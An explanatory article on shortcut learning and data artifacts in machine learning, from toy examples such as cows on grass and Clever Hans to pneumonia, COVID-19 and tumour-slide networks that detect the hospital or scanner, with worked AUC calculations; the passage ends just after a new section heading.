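# Data artifacts and problem representation in machine learning

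## What a benchmark score measures, and what a representation is

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that tells cows from camels, a programmer collects photographs, attaches the right answer, called a label, to each, and runs a procedure that searches for a rule connecting photographs to labels. The resulting program is called a model. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are shared collections of labelled examples with an agreed way of scoring.

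A high score shows that a model gives right answers on that collection. It is weaker evidence that the model has the ability the benchmark is named after, because nearly every collection contains regularities that its makers didn't intend. If all the cow pictures came from one photographer whose camera prints the date in a corner, a model could use the date stamp to identify the cows. The date stamp is a data artifact, which is a regularity that comes from how people gathered, labelled or processed the data rather than from the subject of the task. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark because of an artifact and fails where the artifact is missing.

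Whether a model learns a shortcut or the rule its developers intended also depends on representation, which covers how people pose the task, the form in which the model receives each example, and the features it computes to produce its answer.

### Training and the held-out test

Ordinary training adjusts a model until it makes few mistakes on the examples at hand. For a rule f and n examples, each an input x with a label y, the procedure tries to lower the average

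(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where the loss measures how bad an answer is, in the simplest case 0 for right and 1 for wrong. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. "Risk" is the error a rule would make on average over everything it might meet, and "empirical" signals that the training examples stand in for everything. The formula has no term for why a rule gets its answers right.

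A large enough model can reach low training error by storing the examples. *Generalization*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines overfitting as fitting the training data more closely than the underlying distribution, the source of the examples. The usual safeguard is to shuffle the collection, set part of it aside as a test set before training, and score the finished model on that part only. A model that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on the test set.

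This practice has a good record. *Datasets*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, traces some of it to a 1986 speech-recognition programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Sponsors had grown wary because researchers in the field promised more than they delivered, so the programme manager, Charles Wayne, graded projects on shared data. The speech collection TIMIT, whose prototype was released on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had separate training and test parts.

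The shuffle makes the two parts of the collection alike, up to chance, in every respect, including those nobody intended. Statisticians call such data "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d. If a date stamp marks 95% of the cows in the collection, it marks about 95% of them in each part, so a model that identifies cows by the stamp passes the test. The held-out score can reveal that a model has fitted the peculiarities of single examples, but not that it has fitted a peculiarity of the whole collection.

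MNIST, for decades a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, shows how reshuffling data can limit what a test set measures. In the original data, the training digits came from two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high-school students, according to *Fairness and Machine Learning*. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources and split the mixture again. The new test set was a fair sample of the same mixture, so it was suitable for comparing methods, but it no longer measured whether a model trained on the employees' handwriting could read the students'.

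A botched split between training and test data is a different fault and is easier to repair. *Why Doesn't My Model Work?* (Michael Lones, *The Gradient*, 2024) describes a group of papers on predicting premature birth in which researchers generated extra, slightly altered examples before splitting the data, so near-copies of test cases ended up in the training set. When reviewers redid the split properly, accuracy fell from almost perfect to little better than chance. Redoing the split doesn't fix an artifact that runs evenly through the data, because the split was already correct.

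### Cows and camels

Take 1,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels. In 95% of them the background matches the animal: grass behind a cow, sand behind a camel. Suppose a learner can find two rules. One goes by the background and is right in 950 photographs. The other goes by body shape and is right in 900, since some animals face the camera or stand behind a fence. If the shape rule's mistakes have nothing to do with the background, the photographs divide like this:

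| | Background rule right | Background rule wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Shape rule wrong | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

If we set aside 200 photographs at random, on average 190 of them will have a matching background, and about 19 in 20 such splits will have between 185 and 195. The background rule therefore scores roughly 95% on both the training set and the held-out set, compared with 90% on both for the shape rule. The background rule is better by the standard of empirical risk minimisation, and a leaderboard would rank it first.

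Then someone photographs cows and camels in zoos, where the background is unrelated to the species. The background rule's accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing, while the shape rule's stays at 90%. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. An external test scores a model on independently gathered data. In general, the background rule's accuracy equals the share of photographs whose background matches the species, so it beats the shape rule only when that share exceeds 90%.

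In this example, a learner that weighs both cues perfectly will give the same answers as the background rule. The cues disagree in 140 photographs, and the background is right in 95 of those and the shape in 45. The learner should therefore side with the background whenever the cues disagree, and use shape only to adjust its confidence.

More photographs from the same source do not help either. A million of them would make the 95% figure more precise without changing it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) reports that systematic biases in real datasets survive even when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. It also cites the real counterpart of the example, image classifiers that fail on a cow on a beach.

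Researchers can detect the background rule using only the original data. About ten of the 200 test photographs show an animal on the wrong ground, and the rule gets all ten wrong. But someone has to suspect the background first and sort the photographs by it, because the average score doesn't distinguish those ten errors from any others. Researchers also disagree about what counts as an artifact, and grass is a debatable case because cows do live on it.

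### A horse and some tanks

The classic precedent is Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited him in the early 1900s. In 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a vet and a circus manager, found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. People who knew the answer unconsciously tensed as the taps approached it and relaxed at the right one, and Hans stopped when they relaxed.

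In machine learning terms, each new sum was a held-out test, and Hans passed these tests because he wasn't relying on memorised answers. Putting blinkers on him was the distribution shift. Hans had a real and rather impressive skill, but it wasn't arithmetic.

In the computer-age version of the story, the US military trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognise the weather because all the tank pictures were taken at the same time of day. The story is probably a legend. Lones adds "allegedly", Geirhos and colleagues list it as the "tank legend", and neither source cites a report of the experiment. The mechanism it describes is still sound, and is the same as in the example of the cows and camels.

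Geirhos and colleagues draw a rule from such cases, adapting one that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for the study of animals. Researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. This seems right as a burden of proof, but it cannot settle whether a particular model has the ability, because a model that did would also score high.

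### Four levels of decision rule

To say more precisely what a score leaves open, Geirhos and colleagues built a toy task. Each image contains one white shape, a star or a moon. In the training images the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network learned to sort them and did well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to random guessing. They use the task to sort decision rules into nested sets, each inside the one before:

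1. All possible rules, most of them useless. "Star whenever there is a white pixel" answers "star" every time.
2. Rules that fit the training images, including overfitted ones that break down on new images of the same kind.
3. Rules that also fit the held-out images. Shape qualifies, but so does position, and so does counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. The intended rule, which keeps working when the position and size of the shapes change.

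An ordinary benchmark score weeds out the useless and the overfitted rules. Position, pixel count and shape all earn full marks.

The intended rule exists only in the minds of the people who made the task. *The Gradient*'s *Shortcuts* (2020), a popular account by three of the same researchers, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape to position or the reverse. That is true of the data alone, but the network's architecture makes position the more likely choice. The network was fully connected, meaning that each pixel has its own weight. With positive weights for pixels in the two star quarters and negative weights for those in the two moon quarters, a single weighted sum over the image gives the answer. Recognising a star's outline wherever it appears requires a much more complex computation. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every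 position, could not have taken this shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues note, so the same images can lead to different rules in different architectures.

To tell a shortcut from the intended rule, researchers need test data that differ systematically from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues want such a test to have a clear distribution shift, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle with it. Requiring difficulty makes sense for researchers with limited time, but a set of tests picked because models fail them will overstate how often models fail.

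### Why examples never settle the rule alone

Something other than the images must have made the toy network favour position. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that every learner needs something besides its training data to favour one generalization over another.

Three yes-or-no features distinguish eight kinds of object. A rule assigns yes or no to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. If a learner is given the right answers for five kinds, eight rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the three missing answers. For each unseen kind, four of these rules assign yes and four assign no. A sixth example would leave four rules, split evenly on each of the two remaining kinds. A learner that favours no rule over another therefore knows only the answers it was given and has no basis for predicting the rest.

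A learner that predicts new cases therefore needs some further basis for choosing a rule. Mitchell called this bias and defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of ways to select a bias). The usual term today is inductive bias, which does not imply a defect. Suppose the learner in the count considers only rules that depend on at most one feature. There are eight of these (always yes, always no, and each feature taken straight or reversed), and any two of them agree on at most four kinds of object. Five different examples therefore leave at most one consistent rule, which the learner can apply to every kind of object it has not seen.

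But if the true rule depends on two features, this learner will never find it, however many examples it gets. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) make the general point that a learner needs a language for expressing concepts, and that an unsuitable language may make the right concept impossible to describe and therefore impossible to learn. They propose a framework in which the program extends its own language when the existing one is inadequate.

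Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which determines the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which determines the order in which it searches them. The stars-and-moons example shows both. Representational bias prevents the convolutional network from expressing the position rule. The fully connected network can in principle express either rule, so its preference for position is procedural: training found that rule first. Geirhos and colleagues attribute such preferences to the combination of architecture, loss function, optimisation procedure and training data. Including the training data makes this a looser use of "bias" than Mitchell's, which covered only what the data do not supply. Why training so often finds the shortcut is a separate research question.

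### Reading a clock

Utgoff and Mitchell's "language" is one sense of representation. In current machine learning, it helps to distinguish three senses. The problem statement is the choice of input, label and score to raise. The input encoding is the form in which an example reaches the model, such as pixels, tokens (the chunks of text that language models process) or lists of numbers. The learned representation is the set of features that the model computes from its input and bases its answer on.

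François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* illustrates problem representation with the task of reading a clock. The input is a picture of a clock face, and the output is the time it shows, such as half past three.

Even the problem statement leaves room for choice. One could treat the 720 minutes on a twelve-hour dial as separate categories and count right answers. Then, if the clock shows 3:30, an answer of 3:29 is as wrong as 9:15. One could instead make the label the number of minutes after twelve and score the size of the error. Then 3:29 is nearly right, but 11:59 and 12:00 are treated as 719 minutes apart instead of one. *Fairness and Machine Learning* also treats the dataset as part of the problem statement, because in practice the examples determine which problem people end up solving.

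The encoding determines how much the model has left to learn. A grey image of a clock at 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, hardly any of which means much alone. The model has to find the hands among the numerals and reflections, tell the long one from the short one, work out where each points and turn that into a time. Chollet suggests a convolutional network and a fair amount of computing for this version of the problem.

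Suppose instead that the model receives the coordinates of the tips of the hands. With the centre of the dial at zero, a minute hand of length 1 and an hour hand of length 0.6, half past three is (0, −1) for the minute hand and (0.58, −0.16) for the hour hand. This reduces the input from ten thousand numbers to four. The model still has to learn how a point relates to a direction, but a simple learner can approximate that trigonometry from a modest number of examples.

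If the input instead gives the angles of a clock's hands, measured clockwise from twelve, two divisions and some rounding give the time, so there is nothing left to learn. For example, the hour hand might be at 105 degrees and the minute hand at 180. The hour hand moves 30 degrees an hour, and 105 ÷ 30 = 3.5, so the hour is 3. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute, and 180 ÷ 6 = 30, so the time is 3:30.

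A person or program still has to get the angles out of the photograph, which was the hard part all along, and this limits what the example proves. A good encoding often moves the work to an earlier stage without eliminating it. Moving the work helps when the conversion is easy (for example, with a sensor on the spindle) or when people already understand that part of the problem well enough to program it by hand.

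Replacing the pixels with the angles of the two hands also changes which shortcuts are possible. Sellers usually photograph watches set to about ten past ten. A model trained on the pixels of catalogue pictures could learn to answer 10:10 whenever it detects studio lighting, and this would raise its score on a held-out set from the same catalogues. The angles carry no information about the lighting, so a model given only the angles cannot depend on it.

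When the input is pixels, the conversion has to happen inside the network. Its layers compute features of the image, and if training goes well, some of those features will carry roughly the same information as the angles of the hands, which leaves the last layer with the easy part. But nobody specifies which features the network learns. A network that relies on the hands can have the same held-out score as one that relies on the lighting. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the features directly or test the networks on a photograph of a watch taken under studio lights at twenty to five.

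## Medical scans: networks that recognise the hospital

X-rays contain many cues comparable to the studio lighting in the watch photographs. A technician places a small metal marker on the patient to show left or right, and its style varies between hospitals. Scanners from different manufacturers process the picture differently. When patients are too ill to travel to the radiology department, staff bring a portable machine to the bed. These cues often correlate with disease without being part of it, because hospitals and wards treat different kinds of patients.

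In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a network can gain from such cues. They collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network run by Indiana University. Following an earlier design, CheXNet, they trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia using the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and kept the Indiana images for external testing.

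Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The difference was partly due to the patients, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. It was also partly due to the labels. Computer programs derived the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports. The Mount Sinai program counted an image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so its positive labels did not mean quite the same thing as NIH's.

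### AUC, and what the hospital's name is worth

A pneumonia network gives each image a score, and patients whose images score above a chosen cut-off get a closer look. To compare networks without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC (or AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the share of sick patients caught against the share of healthy patients flagged by mistake at every possible cut-off. The AUC is also the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

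Adding more healthy patients of the same kind leaves the AUC unchanged. It is therefore a safe measure for hospitals with different rates of disease when each hospital is scored separately, but not when the hospitals are pooled.

Take a rule that ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai image a 1 and every NIH image a 0. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 images with pneumonia and 27,881 without. NIH supplied 1,353 with and 110,767 without. So 91.5% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of those without came from NIH. A random pair is then one of four kinds:

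| Image with pneumonia | Image without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 1 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | ½ |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | ½ |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0 |

The AUC is 0.731 + ½ × 0.252 = 0.857. For any rule that sorts patients into two groups, this equals the average of the shares sorted correctly, here 91.5% of patients with pneumonia and 79.9% of those without. Zech and colleagues applied the same rule to their test patients, about a fifth of the total, and got 0.861, which many readers would take for the score of a decent pneumonia detector.

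### Scores at home and away

The networks themselves had these AUCs on held-out patients:

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals hardly changed the score at either one, yet the same network scored 0.931 on the two test sets combined, well above its score on each alone. In about a quarter of the combined pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and the network ranks 80.5% of these pairs correctly at one hospital and 73.3% at the other. To reach 0.931 overall, it must correctly rank about 98% of the pairs with one image from each hospital. Sorting by hospital alone also ranks about 98% of those pairs correctly. A rule that sorted images by hospital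 first, and used the network only to order the images within each hospital, would score about 0.93.

At Indiana the network trained on both scored 0.815, significantly below its internal score of 0.931. This often-quoted drop doesn't indicate that pooling made the network worse for outsiders, since 0.815 was the highest of the three scores at Indiana. There isn't good evidence that pooling helped them either, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The internal score was misleading because neither hospital would have seen that performance on its own patients.

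The gap looks larger when the network is judged as a screening test. For each test set, Zech and colleagues chose the cut-off at which the network caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. On the pooled data, it then wrongly flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia. At Indiana it wrongly flagged 77% of them, and only 1.3% of all the images it flagged showed pneumonia. The 1.3% is low partly because pneumonia was rare at Indiana, but the 77% doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

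A network can sort images by hospital only if the images contain signs of the hospital. To test for such signs, the researchers trained another network to identify each image's source. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (over 99.9% of each), and for about 96% of Indiana's. The metal markers were a strong cue, but cropping them out would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into a grid of 49 squares, on average about 36 of the squares were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

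Restricting the data to one hospital doesn't solve the problem either. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable scans came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers discovered why the task was so easy only after looking through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

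### Changing only the split

The evidence so far shows that a network could have used the hospital to make its predictions, but not that the pneumonia network did. Indiana differs from the other two systems in its patients, its machines and how people labelled its images, and the drop in score could come from any of these.

Another reason for caution is that the network trained only at Mount Sinai scored 0.862 on the pooled set, more than at either hospital, even though it had never seen an NIH image and so couldn't have learned that pneumonia is rare at NIH. That score means it correctly ranked roughly 89% of the pairs with one image from each hospital. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and their lungs looked it, or perhaps the network had learned to associate signs of a portable scanner with illness and those signs were more common at Mount Sinai, but the scores don't show which.

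Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and equal rates for men and women. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, then trained a network on each cohort. The AUCs in the hospital-only column come from applying the averaging rule above to each cohort's make-up. The other AUCs come from their paper.

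| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, internal test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia cases were split evenly between the hospitals, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. As the split became more uneven, the internal score rose, but the network did no better at Indiana. The hospitals, the number of patients, the overall pneumonia rate and the training procedure stayed fixed, so the rise must have come from the link the researchers had introduced between hospital and disease.

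The internal score rose both when nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai (top row) and when nearly all came from NIH (bottom rows). Mount Sinai's cases may be easier to spot, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because the score would then have fallen in the bottom rows.

The Indiana column is weaker evidence. Its scores fall from 0.732 to 0.641, plausibly because networks learned less about lungs when the hospital was a good cue, but the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The gap between the internal and external scores is secure evidence. It was absent in the balanced cohort and significant in the other four.

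*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a much newer kind of scan. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. The researchers compared four machines of the same commercial model and found that each had its own pattern of sensor noise, laser energy and broken or badly timed sensors. Two of the machines had supplied scans of people with and without peripheral artery disease. After the researchers had corrected the faults they knew of, a network could still tell these two machines apart with an AUC of 1.0. When the network received a patch of tissue only 3 millimetres square, its AUC was 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

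They then varied the link between machine and disease, measured by a coefficient that is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when one determines the other. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people and equal numbers from each machine, a coefficient of 0.5 or −0.5 means that three quarters of the patients fit the pattern. A network trained on data with a coefficient of −0.5 did well on test data with the same link or a stronger one, but its AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. A network trained without the link scored about the same on all the test data. A network trained with a perfect link classified patients by machine alone. Zech and colleagues had changed training and test data together; Bender and colleagues also varied the test data separately, which showed how the same trained network's performance changed with the link.

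### COVID-19: one source for the sick, another for the healthy

In 2020, researchers accidentally created a perfect link between the source of an X-ray and its label. Early in the pandemic, there were few public X-rays of people with COVID-19. Several groups combined these with X-rays of people without the disease from older collections, and reported networks that detected COVID-19 very accurately. Since every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, any consistent difference between the sources perfectly predicted the label.

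DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. The 408 positive images came from an online repository filled largely with figures from scientific papers. The negatives came from the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used, all taken by 2015. The network did very well on held-out images, but DeGrave and colleagues calculated that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. They also trained a network on the Valencian images and tested it on the first dataset. The Valencian positives and negatives came from one region and one research team, which should have made them more alike, but this network also did well on held-out images from its own source and badly on the first dataset.

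Such a drop could have causes other than shortcuts. A large network might pick up more accidental detail than a small one, so the researchers tried simpler models, but the gap did not shrink. The two positive groups might also differ medically. Journals tend to print X-rays in which the disease is visible, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive even when the lungs look clear. The researchers relabelled the Valencian images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive, but the gap remained.

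They also made two kinds of edit that left the lungs unchanged. First, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times, and hardly any had as large an effect. Second, they moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive images, and this multiplied the estimated odds by about 700.

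The X-rays also contained real signs of COVID-19. The researchers trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they resembled positive ones. It changed the markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect. A network could therefore learn to detect signs of the disease, but it could also rely on other cues that predicted the training labels perfectly.

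DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of disease. Half of it had disappeared in Valencia, and they reason that some of the rest must have come from shortcuts that worked in both places, such as the patient's position. They may well be right, but they did not measure how much of the performance those shortcuts explained. More importantly, a shortcut can pass an external test. Networks could also recognise the patient's sex, and whether the beam had passed from front to back or back to front, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both places, a network can use it in both.

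Researchers can detect some of these faults before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positives from the negatives in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The test found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The test covers only the properties these networks respond to, so a dataset that passes may still contain other shortcuts, such as markers or visible shoulders.

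### Beer and refried beans

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient abstained from beer or from refried beans, which no doctor would look for in an X-ray. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, described the accuracy as surprisingly high in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a later commentary on medical AI, calls the result for beans moderate.

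According to the researchers, the networks picked up cues such as the X-ray equipment and the clinic's markers, which can vary with patients' habits. A network could even learn to predict the year an image was taken. Attempts to remove such cues had little success, because a network that lost one would use another it had previously ignored. This is consistent with the NIH images, where most individual squares contained enough information to identify the hospital.

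A knee X-ray may well carry some information about a person's age, sex and weight, all of which have something to do with diet, and a very knowledgeable observer might use them to guess better than chance. So the commentary goes too far when it says the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. But the experiment does show how little we can conclude from accuracy alone. If the same researchers had found that knee X-rays predict some early sign of heart disease, the networks might have scored just as high and used the same cues, but the result would have sounded like a discovery.

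Some surprising predictions do appear to be discoveries. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* lists several, including networks that predict how much pain patients feel from knee X-rays and networks that estimate blood pressure and smoking from photographs of the retina. A radiologist's disbelief is therefore a poor test of whether a result is real. A better test is to run the same method on labels that should have nothing to do with the anatomy. If a network can predict whether patients drink beer from their knee X-rays nearly as well as it predicts their pain, the pain result needs more support.

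### Tumour slides

Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tumour under a microscope. To choose a treatment, doctors often also need a separate molecular test for biomarkers, such as a mutation in a particular gene. A network that predicts biomarkers from images of the slices would be faster and cheaper than the test.

These networks can also learn to recognise the hospital. UChicago Medicine's *Artificial intelligence models to analyze cancer images can take shortcuts* describes research in which networks easily identified the institution that submitted a slide and used it to predict the patient's outcome. In 2026, a group led from the University of Warwick published a study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on a different kind of cue, which comes from the tumours themselves.

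Some biomarkers tend to occur together. Mutations in the gene BRAF often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which short repeated stretches of DNA change length because the cell no longer repairs copying errors properly. A network trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore learn to recognise MSI instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 tumours have MSI and half of those have the mutation, while only 40 of the other 800 do. Predicting the mutation from MSI alone gives an AUC of 0.80 across all the tumours but, as in the example of the two hospitals, only 0.5 within each group.

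The Warwick group looked for this pattern by measuring the accuracy of existing methods within subgroups. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026). Accuracy often fell substantially when the researchers looked only at, for example, high-grade breast cancers or tumours with MSI. They also compared the networks with a very simple predictor, the tumour's grade, which pathologists already assign by judging how abnormal the cells look. On certain tasks, the networks were right slightly more than 80% of the time and grade alone about 75%, according to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. The gain of about five points may be useful, but it is much smaller than the 80% figure alone suggests.

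It is debatable whether these are shortcuts in the strict sense. The link between BRAF and MSI exists in the tumours however carefully the slides are gathered, so it isn't a data artifact, and an external test would tend to miss a network's reliance on it. *Role of AI and digital pathology for colorectal immuno-oncology* cites networks that predicted MSI in colorectal cancer with an AUC of 0.96 on outside patients. A score that high makes a hospital shortcut unlikely as the main explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the performance comes from MSI and how much from traits that accompany it. MSI prediction in colorectal cancer is one of the tasks on which the Warwick group saw performance fall within subgroups.

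A network that reports a BRAF mutation when it detects MSI will be wrong about patients whose tumours have one without the other. For these patients, a separate BRAF test gives the doctor information that MSI status could not.

### Remedies

External tests are usually demanded, with good reason, since only data from Indiana and Valencia exposed the flaws in the networks described above. But one outside hospital is a small sample of hospitals, and it may share practices with the first or have few patients with the disease, as Indiana did. Zech and colleagues recommend testing on a varied group of hospitals. They also note that an external score can be higher than the internal one, for example if the outside labels are more careful. By September 2026 the problem was still unsolved for tumour slides. The review *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal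 Cancer* calls generalisation to new settings the central barrier.

Stratified scoring means computing the score separately for each hospital, scanner or tumour type. It takes almost no extra work when the records exist, and it would have shown at once that the 0.931 was misleading. The weakest subgroup's score, called worst-group accuracy when the metric is accuracy, serves a similar purpose. As with the cows and camels, someone has to suspect the cue first, and nobody at Mount Sinai would have thought to sort images by whether the archive had reversed black and white. Small subgroups also give noisy scores.

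Balanced sampling makes the shortcut useless for predicting the diagnosis, as it did in the cohort with equal pneumonia rates. But balancing usually means discarding data, and it only addresses shortcuts based on the variables that people balance. It was impossible with the early COVID-19 collections because some sources had only positive cases and others had none.

Some researchers instead try to remove the unwanted information from the learned representation. *xDEEP-MSI* describes a network for predicting MSI whose training penalises features that reveal which research project a slide came from. The features' dependence on the project fell from 0.17 to 0.02 (0 means no dependence), while their dependence on MSI rose from 0.08 to 0.21. Removing information about the project did not stop the network from detecting MSI, and seems to have helped. This method also needs a list of the things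 to remove, and the knee X-rays suggest that other shortcuts may replace them. The problem is becoming more urgent as hospitals adapt large pre-trained networks to many purposes. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a set of tools for detecting shortcuts, warns that a shortcut in the features of such a network can spread to every task built on it.

Looking at what the network uses would avoid the need for a list, and DeGrave and colleagues think such checks should come before any clinical use. In their marker experiment, for example, they found a suspicious region on a map of the network's most influential pixels and then changed that region, which gave stronger evidence than the map alone. *Mask of Truth*, which covered up parts of medical images, found clear signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but the AUC gave no such sign in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The study also warns that a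 network may depend on the right part of an image and still use the wrong feature there.

### When the cue is fair evidence

A serious objection is that doctors constantly use context too, and should. A cough means something different in an intensive care unit than in a student clinic. If Mount Sinai's X-rays show pneumonia thirty times as often as NIH's, a risk estimate should reflect that, and the source of the X-ray will remain a useful cue as long as each hospital's mix of patients stays the same. On this view, a cue becomes a shortcut when people use the model in a place where the cue doesn't hold.

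The reply is statistically correct, and it explains why 0.931 is a valid estimate of how well the network would rank a mixed set of X-rays from the two hospitals. But hardly anyone needs to rank such a set. A radiologist at Mount Sinai sees only Mount Sinai's patients, so knowing the hospital doesn't help to rank them, and the relevant figure for her is 0.805.

Her department's scanner does distinguish patients, because the odds of pneumonia were about 1.4 times as high on the wards as in the emergency department. A network that detects the department will therefore be somewhat more accurate, legitimately, for as long as each department keeps its machines. But the radiologist already knows where her patient is. If she assumes the network's score reflects only the lungs and then adjusts it for the ward, she counts the ward twice and multiplies the odds by about 2 rather than 1.4. And if the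 hospital buys new scanners, the cue may disappear or reverse without anyone noticing.

A cue can also be stable across hospitals and have little clinical use, as Zech and colleagues illustrate with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that detects tubes might pass an external test at any hospital. But a patient with a tube has already been diagnosed, and the patient who most needs the network has just arrived in the emergency department and doesn't have a tube yet.

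Models that use medical records are especially prone to this problem because much of a record describes what doctors did. Epic, whose record-keeping software many hospitals use, supplies a model that estimates inpatients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order blood cultures and start antibiotics. If a model's inputs include those orders, or anything that usually follows from them, its score will rise for patients the staff are already worried about. Those predictions would be accurate, and probably at other hospitals too, but the staff would already suspect sepsis when the alarm came. An AUC computed over the whole hospital stay mixes these late alarms with early ones. To find out what the model adds, a hospital would have to evaluate only the predictions made before the first of those orders.

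## Questions answered without the premise or the picture

Someone had to suspect the hospital shortcut before it could be exposed. When a task's input has two parts, such as a question and a picture, researchers can use a check that needs less foresight, called a partial-input baseline. They delete a part that the task should require and measure how well a model does with the rest. If the model scores well above guessing, the remaining part contains clues to the answer, even if researchers don't know what those clues are.

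### Hypotheses written to order

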